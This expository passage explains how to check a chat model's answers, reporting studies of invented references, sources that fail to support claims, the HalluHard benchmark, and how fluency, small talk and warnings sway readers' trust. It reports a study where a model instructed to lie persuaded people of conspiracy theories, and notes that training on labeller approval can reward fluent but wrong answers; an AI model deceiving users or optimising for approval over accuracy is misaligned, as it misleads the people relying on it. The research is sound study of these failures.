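4. See whether it supports the claim.
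5. Decide whether the source is itself right and up to date.

Searching for a cited paper's title comes first because it takes seconds and can show that the paper doesn't exist, before anyone spends minutes reading closely enough to judge a claim.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose an answer states that a 2019 guideline recommends 5 mg a day for adults and half that for people with kidney disease. This sentence contains at least three claims to check: that the guideline exists, that it recommends the adult dose, and that it recommends the reduced dose. A reader who finds the adult dose in the guideline may assume the reduced dose is there too.

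Even careful readers miss some claims. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduate students pick out every cited claim in ten answers to research questions. Both students identified the same 120 claims. A program found those and eight more, seven of which were real claims that one or both students had missed. The answers contained 12 or 13 cited claims on average, so checking even one in full takes a lot of work.

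Splitting an answer too finely can also cause mistakes in checking. If a program defines a function in one line and uses it in another, someone who looks up only the second line will find no such function and may wrongly call it invented. Fan and colleagues therefore judged each answer containing code as a whole.

If a claim has no citation, the reader has to find a source for it before taking the remaining steps. Most of the studies below cover only cited claims, so their results don't show how often uncited claims are wrong.

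### Invented references

At the second step, the reader may find that the cited work doesn't exist, which was very common with early chat models. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked the 636 references in short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

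*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, a 2024 study of chatbot references on a common shoulder problem, found that 40% of GPT-3.5's references and 91% of Google Bard's were invented. GPT-4 again had the lowest share of the three. Bard often gave several versions of the same invented paper with similar titles and journal names, a warning sign that a reader can spot without searching.

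In June 2025 researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, asking for six short reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented, 64 referred to real works but contained errors, and 77 were entirely correct (Mallett 2025, *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*).

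A larger study from July 2026, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, covered 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery. The table compares the results. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures in the last column are calculated from the published error rates among real references.

| Model | Invented | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 18% | 62% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 20% | 44% |
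| ChatGPT-5 (2026) | 7% | 49% |

The share of invented references has fallen since 2023, but the share that are entirely correct hasn't clearly risen since GPT-4. This may be partly because the studies counted errors differently. The orthopaedic study, for example, also checked each reference's number in PubMed, the main database of medical articles, and found it wrong in 37% of references. The title was wrong in 31%, which is a more serious error. All the references were correct in only 28 of 350 answers.

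Some models invent references far more often than others. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is more than two years newer than GPT-4, so a recent model isn't necessarily better at this. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano also gave far fewer references, about 3,300 to 3,600 each, compared with at least 5,400 for each of the other models. The study used an automatic score to decide which references were real, so it may have counted some real works with garbled details as invented.

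Invented references also get past professionals. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described AI hallucinations in a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The detection company GPTZero warned that invented citations were becoming more common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Ansari of 100 invented citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Two thirds of the citations were entirely made up, and 27 had some details corrupted. Many of the papers' reviewers could presumably have recognised that a cited paper in their own field didn't exist, if they had looked.

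### What a working link proves

To check a reference, the reader has to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the answer, because an invented reference can have a working link. Many journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's web page. GPT-4o gave a DOI for more than 94% of the references it invented, and Mallett reports that 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects.

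GPT-4o gave invalid DOIs for some of the real works it cited, so a bad link doesn't prove that a work is made up. Searching for the exact title in quotation marks, then for the author and subject, will usually find the work if it exists.

Failing to find a source online is weaker evidence against a citation when the source would normally be in a specialist database. Fan and colleagues' automatic checker rejected a citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers online. A human checker found that the case was real and the page numbers were right. Searching a legal database would be a fairer test of a court citation than searching the open web.

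Models also sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with about 40,000 responses each. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, had also scored 3.6%, so the lowest rate has not improved. Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent.

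Someone who needs references rather than an answer can avoid most of this by starting with a database. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, from October 2026, found that every AI tool except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, returned invented citations. PubMed also found 31 relevant articles that no other tool did, compared with 21 for Claude, the best of the general chat models. Since those 21 were real articles that the PubMed search missed, it makes sense to use both if the reader looks up whatever the model suggests.

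### How HalluHard tests whether sources support claims

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, measures this more thoroughly than earlier tests. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. The research questions are split evenly between obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations and famous ones with more than 1,000.

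Each question starts a conversation. The tested model answers, then another model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. There are two follow-ups, so every conversation has three answers. Each prompt includes an instruction for the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

Outside programming, a program then picks out the cited claims, and the researchers sample five from each answer. To keep costs down, they used 100 questions in each subject, which gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. An automatic checker searches the web in up to five rounds and fetches the full text of pages and PDF files. It then checks whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. For programming, the checker examines the whole answer and fails it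 if the code installs or imports something that doesn't exist or misuses a function.

Reading the full text of a source is an important improvement on SAFE, an older checker that reads only the short extracts a search engine displays. SAFE rejected a claim about rare particle decays that cited a long physics review, because the extracts didn't mention the point. The HalluHard checker opened the review and found the point there. A human reader who relies only on search results or an abstract can make the same mistake as SAFE.

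HalluHard's "hallucination rate" is the share of checked claims that fail or, for programming, the share of answers that fail. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
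| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Even the best combination, Opus 4.5 with search, failed on three claims in ten. The models date from late 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, since GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5, which is only four months older.

These figures measure how often citations fail a strict check, not how often claims are false. A source that supports only part of a claim fails, and so does a reference with one wrong detail. The checker rejected one real physics-education article because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A claim can also be true even though the cited source doesn't contain it. The failure rate still matters to a reader who is relying on the citation.

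### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference failed. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims whose source was real but didn't support them. The last column shows these as a share of all claims with a real source.

| Model | Reference failed | Real source, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of claims with a real source |
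|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 23% | 24% |

The last column shows how often claims failed the next check after their sources were confirmed to exist. For GPT-5.2 with search, about half of them did. Checking only whether the references were real would have caught about one in eight of the model's failures.

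Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn papers' titles better than their details because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. Search doesn't fully solve this, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the search results. Claude's lower rate may be partly due to its choice of sources. It cited more encyclopedias, which are easy to read online, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. An encyclopedia entry that supports the claim is more useful than a paper that doesn't, but a reader checking a medical dose would still want the original source.

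The mismatch between a claim and its cited source is often subtle. In one case, a model wrote that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited a real paper on SimpleQA, but OpenAI chose questions whose answers should not change. In another case, a model cited the *Zatarain's* decision, about the trademark "Fish-Fri", for a general rule on when a pun can be a trademark. The checker accepted this, but a human reader found that the court had ruled on the spelling of one name and set no such rule.

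People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The two students reached the same verdict on 92.5% of claims, and most of their disagreements were about wording. One student required the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The stricter standard is safer for a legal rule or a dose, because a small change in wording can change what the reader should do.

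A model asked for a source after it has made a claim may name the wrong one. CiteME, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could identify the paper cited in an extract from another paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports their accuracy as 4% to 18%, compared with 70% for human experts and 35% for models that could use search tools. Models have improved since, but a source found this way needs the same checks as any other.

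Answers about news have similar faults. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 45% of AI assistants' answers misrepresented news content. The figure includes answers with a serious sourcing problem, so these answers were not necessarily all false. A link to a respected broadcaster is therefore weak evidence that the broadcaster reported what the answer claims.

### Errors that carry over in a conversation

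In law, research and medicine, models failed more often on HalluHard as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. They counted how many of the wrong references in first answers to research questions came up again. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%. Other models repeated between 4% and 13%.

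Repetition can explain only part of the rise, since at least four fifths of the wrong references were not repeated. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, which is harder to get right. In programming, the questions narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function", and the failure rate fell. The comparison with PubMed found that repeated requests didn't change the rate of invented citations, at least in short conversations.

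A reader who finds an invented reference has good reason to start a new chat. If the reference stays in the conversation, the model may use it again, and the repetition could look like confirmation.

### When the source is wrong or out of date

A claim can match its source and still be false. The headline of Mallett's article on GPT-4o states that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time, but the study found that it invented 20% of them. The larger figure, 56%, includes both invented references and real ones with errors such as a wrong page number. The article's summary also wrongly gives 141 as the number of references with errors. There were 141 references to real works, and 64 of those had errors. An answer that repeated the headline and linked to the article would pass the first four steps.

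The usual remedy is to trace the source's information back to its origin, such as from a news article to the study it describes, or from a law firm's summary to the statute. This also protects against documents that contain AI errors. The KPMG report, for example, is a real publication from a well-known firm, so a claim that cites it could pass every step except this last one.

A source's date needs particular attention. "GPT-4 invents 18% of its references" was a fair summary in 2023, but few people now use that model. Signs of an outdated source include an old publication date, a later edition of the same guideline, and amendments to a statute. Location also matters, because a rule that is correct in England may be wrong in Scotland.

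Sometimes the web contains more false accounts than true ones. Full Fact (2026) analysed chatbots' answers about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models repeated misinformation. In some cases Full Fact had not yet written about the claim, and a search might have found only the false version. Other models repeated false claims after a correction was available, so publishing an accurate source doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it.

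### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval works very well when the question is short and the answer is on an easily found page. GPT-5's reasoning model answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95% with web search. About 3% of the answer key is thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

On harder tests the gains are smaller. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from Google's FACTS benchmark, which has separate sets of questions for each skill:

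| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% | 62% |

The first two columns use different questions, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the gain from search. But the models differ much less with search than without it, which suggests that search makes up for a good deal of missing knowledge. The last column shows that a model can have the right document and still give an answer that isn't faithful to it.

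HalluHard shows the same limit, since many claims still went beyond their sources even though search removed most of the reference failures. Search did not improve GPT-5.2's results in law or Opus 4.5's in programming. The legal research tools of 2024 also misdescribed real cases they had retrieved.

Search doesn't eliminate invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, despite having real search results. A model can write an address token by token like any other text, so a product that copied addresses directly from the search results would avoid this error. An earlier comparison of medical chatbots, *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024), found that Bing's chatbot, which could search the web, did about as badly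 on references as GPT-3.5. SciSpace and Elicit, two tools built for finding research papers, did best.

When a search finds nothing useful, the model can abstain or guess. A reader can sometimes recognise a guess because the general statements have citations but the specific figure doesn't, or because the figure's citation leads to a page on the broad subject that never mentions it. Retrieval helps the reader mainly by supplying sources, which the reader still has to open.

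### One answer with five claims

Suppose a librarian asks a chat model whether students can rely on its references, and the model replies with five claims, each with a source. The third is the HalluHard paper's claim about SimpleQA, and the rest of the reply is made up for this example.

| Claim and cited source | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it right and current? |
|---|---|---|---|
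| GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023 (Walters and Wilder) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that model and year |
| The rate had halved by 2025 (a journal article with a DOI) | No: the DOI opens an unrelated paper, and a title search finds nothing | – | – |
| SimpleQA tests time-sensitive knowledge (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | No: the questions have answers that should not change | – |
| ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time (Mallett) | Yes | Yes, in the headline | No: the study found 20% |
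| ChatGPT now invents a fifth of its references (the GPT-4o study) | Yes | Only for GPT-4o in June 2025 | No: a 2026 study of ChatGPT-5 found 7% |

Only the first claim needs no change. A real answer would rarely have so many faults at once, but each of them occurs in the studies above.

The source cited for the second claim is invented, which leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't prove it false. The librarian has to look for other evidence. In the GPT-4o study, the share was 20% in 2025, about the same as GPT-4's 18% in 2023, so the claim that it had halved looks wrong.

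The fourth and fifth claims also contradict each other, since "more than half" and "a fifth" can't both be the share of invented references. Comparing the claims within an answer takes little effort and would have revealed this before the librarian opened any links.

After the check, the librarian can write that GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023, GPT-4o 20% in 2025 and ChatGPT-5 7% in 2026. The figures cover different subjects, so the fall to 7% may be partly due to the subject, orthopaedics. The corrected answer is more useful than the original, but the librarian did much of the work of writing it.

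### How long the check takes

The two students in the HalluHard study spent about ten hours extracting and judging just over 120 claims from ten answers, or roughly an hour per answer and five minutes per claim. It took that long mostly because they had to understand the papers first. At that rate, the librarian's five claims would take about 25 minutes. A legal citation or a simple date would often take less time.

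Few people will spend an hour checking an answer that took a minute to produce, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would change a decision if they were false. Claims about obscure subjects also deserve priority. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess about real but little-known artworks and papers, and abstained more often when the works were invented. In programming, 29% of GPT-5's answers failed in Python, which is very widely used, and more than 60% failed in the less common Scala and Elixir.

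Automatic checkers can do part of the work. The HalluHard checker agreed with the students on 97% of the verdicts about references and 88% of those about support, and its searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers, plus the cost of running the model. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported and the checker misjudges 12% of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It will pass about 65 claims, roughly 4 of them unsupported, and flag about 35. A person who reads only the flagged claims will need about three hours instead of eight.

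The remaining 4 would be hard to find because they are probably subtle, like the *Zatarain's* claim that the checker accepted and a human reader rejected. For a court filing or a prescription, somebody still has to read the source.

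## What readers can tell from the text

Rather than spend an hour checking a chatbot's answer, many people read it and decide whether it sounds right. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people about where they looked for health information and what they did with it. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked the information, so at least 18 had followed advice they hadn't cross-checked.

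These people followed chatbots' advice less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, but they also checked it less often. The group was small, so the true share who check could be between about 9% and 29%.

### Why fluency means less in a model's answer

Readers can judge a human source fairly well by how the writing reads. Someone who can write a clear paragraph on the heating value of coke, with the right units and vocabulary, has usually studied fuels or looked the figure up, because people tend to learn a field's language and its facts together. When their knowledge runs out, many become vague or suggest asking somebody else. Fluency is still only partial evidence of competence, since con artists can write well and some excellent engineers write poorly.

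How much evidence it provides depends on how often wrong answers are fluent too:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose half the people who answer the coke question get it right, and that 90% of the right answers are fluent and precise but only 15% of the wrong ones are. Fluency then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 6, which raises the probability from 50% to 86%. Suppose a model is also right half the time, but 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones are fluent. Fluency then multiplies the odds by only 1.02, which raises the probability from 50% to 50.5%. The model writes fluently more often than the people do, but its fluency is almost no evidence that the figure is correct.

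A model's training data may contain millions of sentences that give a quantity with a unit, but only one that gives the heating value of a particular kind of coke, so the wording stays fluent even when the value is wrong. For the same reason, the wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were well-formed dates.

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus argues that the usual strategies for deciding whether to believe more familiar sources don't carry over easily to chatbots. One such strategy is to rely on a source's record. A reader who finds three errors on a website can reasonably distrust its other pages. But a chatbot may be reliable on capital cities and unreliable on appeal deadlines, and it writes about both in the same tone.

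Researchers in Glasgow make a more radical argument, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* summarises. They say that chatbots "are not trying to convey information at all" and produce "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Even if they are right, a reader can't infer from this that an answer is false. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the hard questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, so most of its answers to them are useful even if it isn't trying to inform anyone.

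### A fluent wrong answer and a curt right one

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether fluency also sways readers who know something about the subject. They made four versions of a chatbot by combining high or low fluency with answers that did or didn't contain hallucinations. The participants had passed a quiz on the subject, but most missed the errors.

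The result that drew attention concerns two of the four versions. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. These two versions differ in both fluency and accuracy, so the tie doesn't show that errors cost a chatbot nothing. These invented ratings on a seven-point scale give two ways to produce the same tie:

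| Version | If fluency and errors both affect ratings | If neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Curt, correct | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, faulty | 4 | 5 |
| Fluent, correct | 6 | 5 |
| Fluent, faulty | 5 | 5 |

In the middle column, errors lower a chatbot's score by one point and fluency raises it by the same amount. Radboud's headline attributes the faulty chatbot's credibility to its fluent language, which implies something like this. The pattern is possible even if most readers missed the errors, because a minority can lower the average. If a quarter of readers noticed the errors and each took off four points, the average would fall by one.

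Under either explanation, the ratings gave no reason to choose the accurate chatbot over the faulty one. The quiz offered limited protection, perhaps because general knowledge of a subject doesn't include every detail. An engineer may know what coke is and how a furnace burns it without remembering whether its heating value is 24.8 or 28.0 million Btu per short ton.

### A chatty assistant with false health advice

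Friendliness can have a similar effect. Liao and Sundar's preregistered experiment in *Chat but Verify* exposed 477 American adults to a health assistant that gave them false information. Some of it was blatantly false, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

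The Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers told participants they were testing Aida, a new assistant based on ChatGPT, but the conversation was scripted. One version of Aida greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

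People trusted the chatty version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgement. The small talk did not strengthen the opposite stereotype, that machines are accurate and objective. So people apparently trusted Aida more because it seemed less like a machine, although its chattiness was not evidence of whether ginger treats cancer.

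The experiment also compared four arrangements for checking the information:

| Arrangement | What participants could do | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Nothing | Baseline |
| Cue | See a small icon warning of possible errors | Almost none |
| Required check | Click a button in order to continue | Lower |
| Optional check | Click the button or skip it | Lower among those who clicked |

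The required check is better evidence than the optional one that checking lowers trust, because the researchers chose at random who had to do it. People who clicked the optional button may have been more sceptical to begin with. Of the 122 people who had that option, 61 used it. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only a fifth of chatbot users reported cross-checking, but these participants had the button in front of them and could check with one click.

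Since Aida's health claims were false, the study can't show whether the tool helps people tell true answers from false ones. A button that made people distrust everything would have lowered trust just as much.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that warmth led users to agree with incorrect answers more often, and that users kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person, with some users always checking and others never doing so. If the wording of an answer gave readers a useful warning, we would expect them to check the doubtful answers and skip the sound ones. Users who check everything don't need such a warning, and those who check nothing either aren't getting one or aren't heeding it.

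Users who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate in that study, perhaps partly because careful people consult more sources. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a chatbot's politeness made them less susceptible to its errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Aida result, because politeness is different from small talk. For example, politeness may leave people more room to disagree, while small talk may just make a chatbot seem more human. Still, developers can't predict the effect of a particular "friendly" style without testing it.

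### How sure readers become

How sure a reader is of a particular answer matters more than the reader's trust in the chatbot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with people's confidence in the same answers, and measured two gaps.

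The *calibration gap* is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. If a model is on average 60% sure of its answers and readers think they are 80% likely to be right, the gap is 20 points. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a natural mistake, because a person who can explain an answer at length has usually thought about it, but a model can write a long explanation for almost any answer, even a wrong one.

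A reader who needs the whole reply to be right should be less confident in a longer one, since each added claim could be wrong. A long explanation is still useful to someone who will check it, because it gives them more claims to look up, but its length is not evidence that it is correct.

Wrong AI advice can also make people less accurate but more confident. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports on five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in all. The researchers asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and supplied AI advice that was regularly wrong. With the advice, people gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as confident in their answers.

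This result shows that feeling sure after reading a chatbot's answer is a poor reason to skip checking it. Before they saw the advice, participants could at least have known that they were unsure about the shirts. The result doesn't show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use, where more of the answers are right, because the questions were hard and the advice was unusually bad.

### What human ratings reward

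Readers' judgments also affect how models write. Post-training rewards outputs that human labellers prefer, and labellers can miss errors just as other readers do.

The same labellers can make a model more or less accurate, depending on whether the answers they compare are equally well written. Suppose 30% of them spot the error and choose the correct answer, while the other 70% choose the better-written one. If the correct answer is curt and the wrong one is fluent, the wrong answer gets 70% of the votes, and training pushes the model towards fluent errors. If both are equally well written, the 70% split evenly, and the correct answer gets 65% of the votes.

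When a model is trained on labellers' choices between answers, the errors they notice should decline faster than the errors they miss. The remaining errors would then be harder to spot than those before training, even if there are fewer of them. Post-training improved GPT-4's answers but made its confidence less reliable. This is consistent with that effect, but it doesn't show that training on approval made any particular error more convincing.

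Labellers may also get worse at spotting errors as the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. A labeller who does this might give a high mark for accuracy to an answer that is merely well organised.

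The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause, and fatigue or a less demanding form could have contributed. Commercial labelling also involves dense material and long hours, so the result is a reasonable warning about it whichever cause mattered most.

There is more direct evidence that people can rate a misleading model above an honest one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially change beliefs in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who talked to the version that promoted the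 theory found it more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than people who talked to the version that debunked it.

Training a model on those ratings would reward the misleading version. The comparison is limited because arguing for a conspiracy theory on instruction is different from getting a tax threshold wrong, and a person who half believes a theory may enjoy hearing it defended. Debunking also produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

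The most effective remedies acted on the model rather than the reader. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less successful at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Neither remedy would help much with unintended errors, because a model can follow an instruction to be accurate and still give the wrong heating value.

### When a warning helps

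A written warning can help readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, at least when the errors are fairly easy to see. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people in the United States rated the accuracy of answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA: a genuine one, one with a subtle falsehood and one with an obvious falsehood.

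One question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white. In the answer with a "minor" hallucination, the sun was pale violet, and in the one with a "major" hallucination, it was a brilliant neon green that space agencies had kept secret. Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind. About half the participants saw a warning next to every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

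| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones, but the effect was small. As measured by partial eta squared, the kind of answer explained 59% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, and the warning explained 2%. Even people who saw the warning rated the minor hallucinations slightly above the middle of the scale, so on average they leaned towards believing false claims, such as that the sun is violet. The warning also led people to click "dislike" more often, but had little effect on what they liked or shared.

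Nahar and colleagues found an effect, while Liao and Sundar found almost none from their cue. Differences in study design may explain this. Nahar and colleagues used a full sentence, repeated it beside 18 answers and asked about accuracy each time, all of which draw attention to errors. Liao and Sundar used a small icon in a single conversation. They also had about 120 people in each of their four verification groups, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the table.

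The same warning would probably help less with domain questions. Most readers know something about the sun's colour, but few know the heating value of coke. The false answers about the sun also had telltale wording. GPT-3.5 began the violet-sun answer with "Surprisingly" and referred to "recent revelations" in the green-sun one. It had been told to fabricate, and ordinary hallucinations usually lack such hints.

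### When hedges and expertise help

Wording that varies with the model's confidence can help readers identify wrong answers, but a general warning can't, because it applies equally to every answer. Steyvers and colleagues also tried explanations whose wording matched how sure the model was internally. Readers' confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they could use signs of doubt when the text contained them.

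This is only as reliable as the model's internal confidence. A developer has to build it in, because the confidence a chatbot states when asked can poorly reflect its internal confidence.

The absence of a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right. In Sadi and colleagues' test of five open-weight models, 78% of the wrong answers to clear questions contained no hedge. If no right answer contained a hedge either, the absence of one would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 1/0.78, or about 1.28. This would raise an 80% chance of being right to about 84%. The gain is smaller if the model also hedges on some of its right answers.

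Expertise helps most when the reader already knows the fact. An infectious-disease specialist who read GPT-3.5's treatment plan for the patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis would probably have recognised the danger from the text alone, but a doctor in another field might have found the plan reasonable. Radboud's participants were more like the second doctor. They knew the subject well enough to pass a quiz but not well enough to notice most of the errors. Such readers can often tell that an answer is on topic and uses the right terms, but they would still have to look up the dose.

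## When a correct answer cannot be confirmed

Two engineers ask a chat model for the higher heating value of coal coke, and both get the correct answer, 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The first uses the figure in a calculation without checking it, while the second confirms it in a published fuel table first. Only the second has a good reason to believe the figure, because the first would have used 28.0 just as readily if the model had given that answer.

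### Truth, justification and certainty

An answer is *true* if it matches the facts, no matter who reads it. A reader is *justified* in believing it if they have adequate grounds, such as a reliable table with the same figure. They are *certain* only if those grounds rule out every possible mistake. The second engineer is justified but not certain, because even a reliable table can contain a misprint.

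A reader can also have good reasons to believe a false answer. acoup.blog's *Collections* (2020), a historian's account of ironmaking, describes coke as "a pure mass of carbon", which is good enough for that purpose. A reader could then look up the heat from burning pure carbon, about 32.8 megajoules per kilogram, and convert it to 28.2 million Btu per short ton. That would seem to confirm the wrong answer, 28.0, and rule out the right one. But coke also contains ash, which doesn't burn, so a ton of coke gives less heat than a ton of carbon.

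In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman recalls Descartes's method of accepting only what he was entirely convinced of. Friedman thinks mathematicians can work this way but considers the method too strict for most other purposes. For example, a doctor who demanded certainty would never prescribe anything. For domain questions, the realistic aim is a justified answer, with stronger justification when a mistake would do more harm.

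### Four kinds of confirmation

What a reader needs in order to confirm an answer depends on the question. These four questions are all about coke:

| Question | What would confirm the answer | Whom or what the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is 24.8 million Btu per short ton the same as 28.8 megajoules per kilogram? | A mechanical check | The calculator and the conversion factors |
| What is the usual heating value of coal coke? | An accessible source | The publisher of the table |
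| Is this coke suitable for a particular old furnace? | Expert judgement | The expert |
| Will the furnace lining survive ten years of burning it? | Evidence that does not yet exist | Nobody can confirm it yet |

How easily a reader can confirm an answer depends on which sources they can access. A reader without a subscription, for example, cannot check an answer against a fuel table behind a paywall. Experts cannot always settle the matter either, because they often disagree on hard questions, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam.

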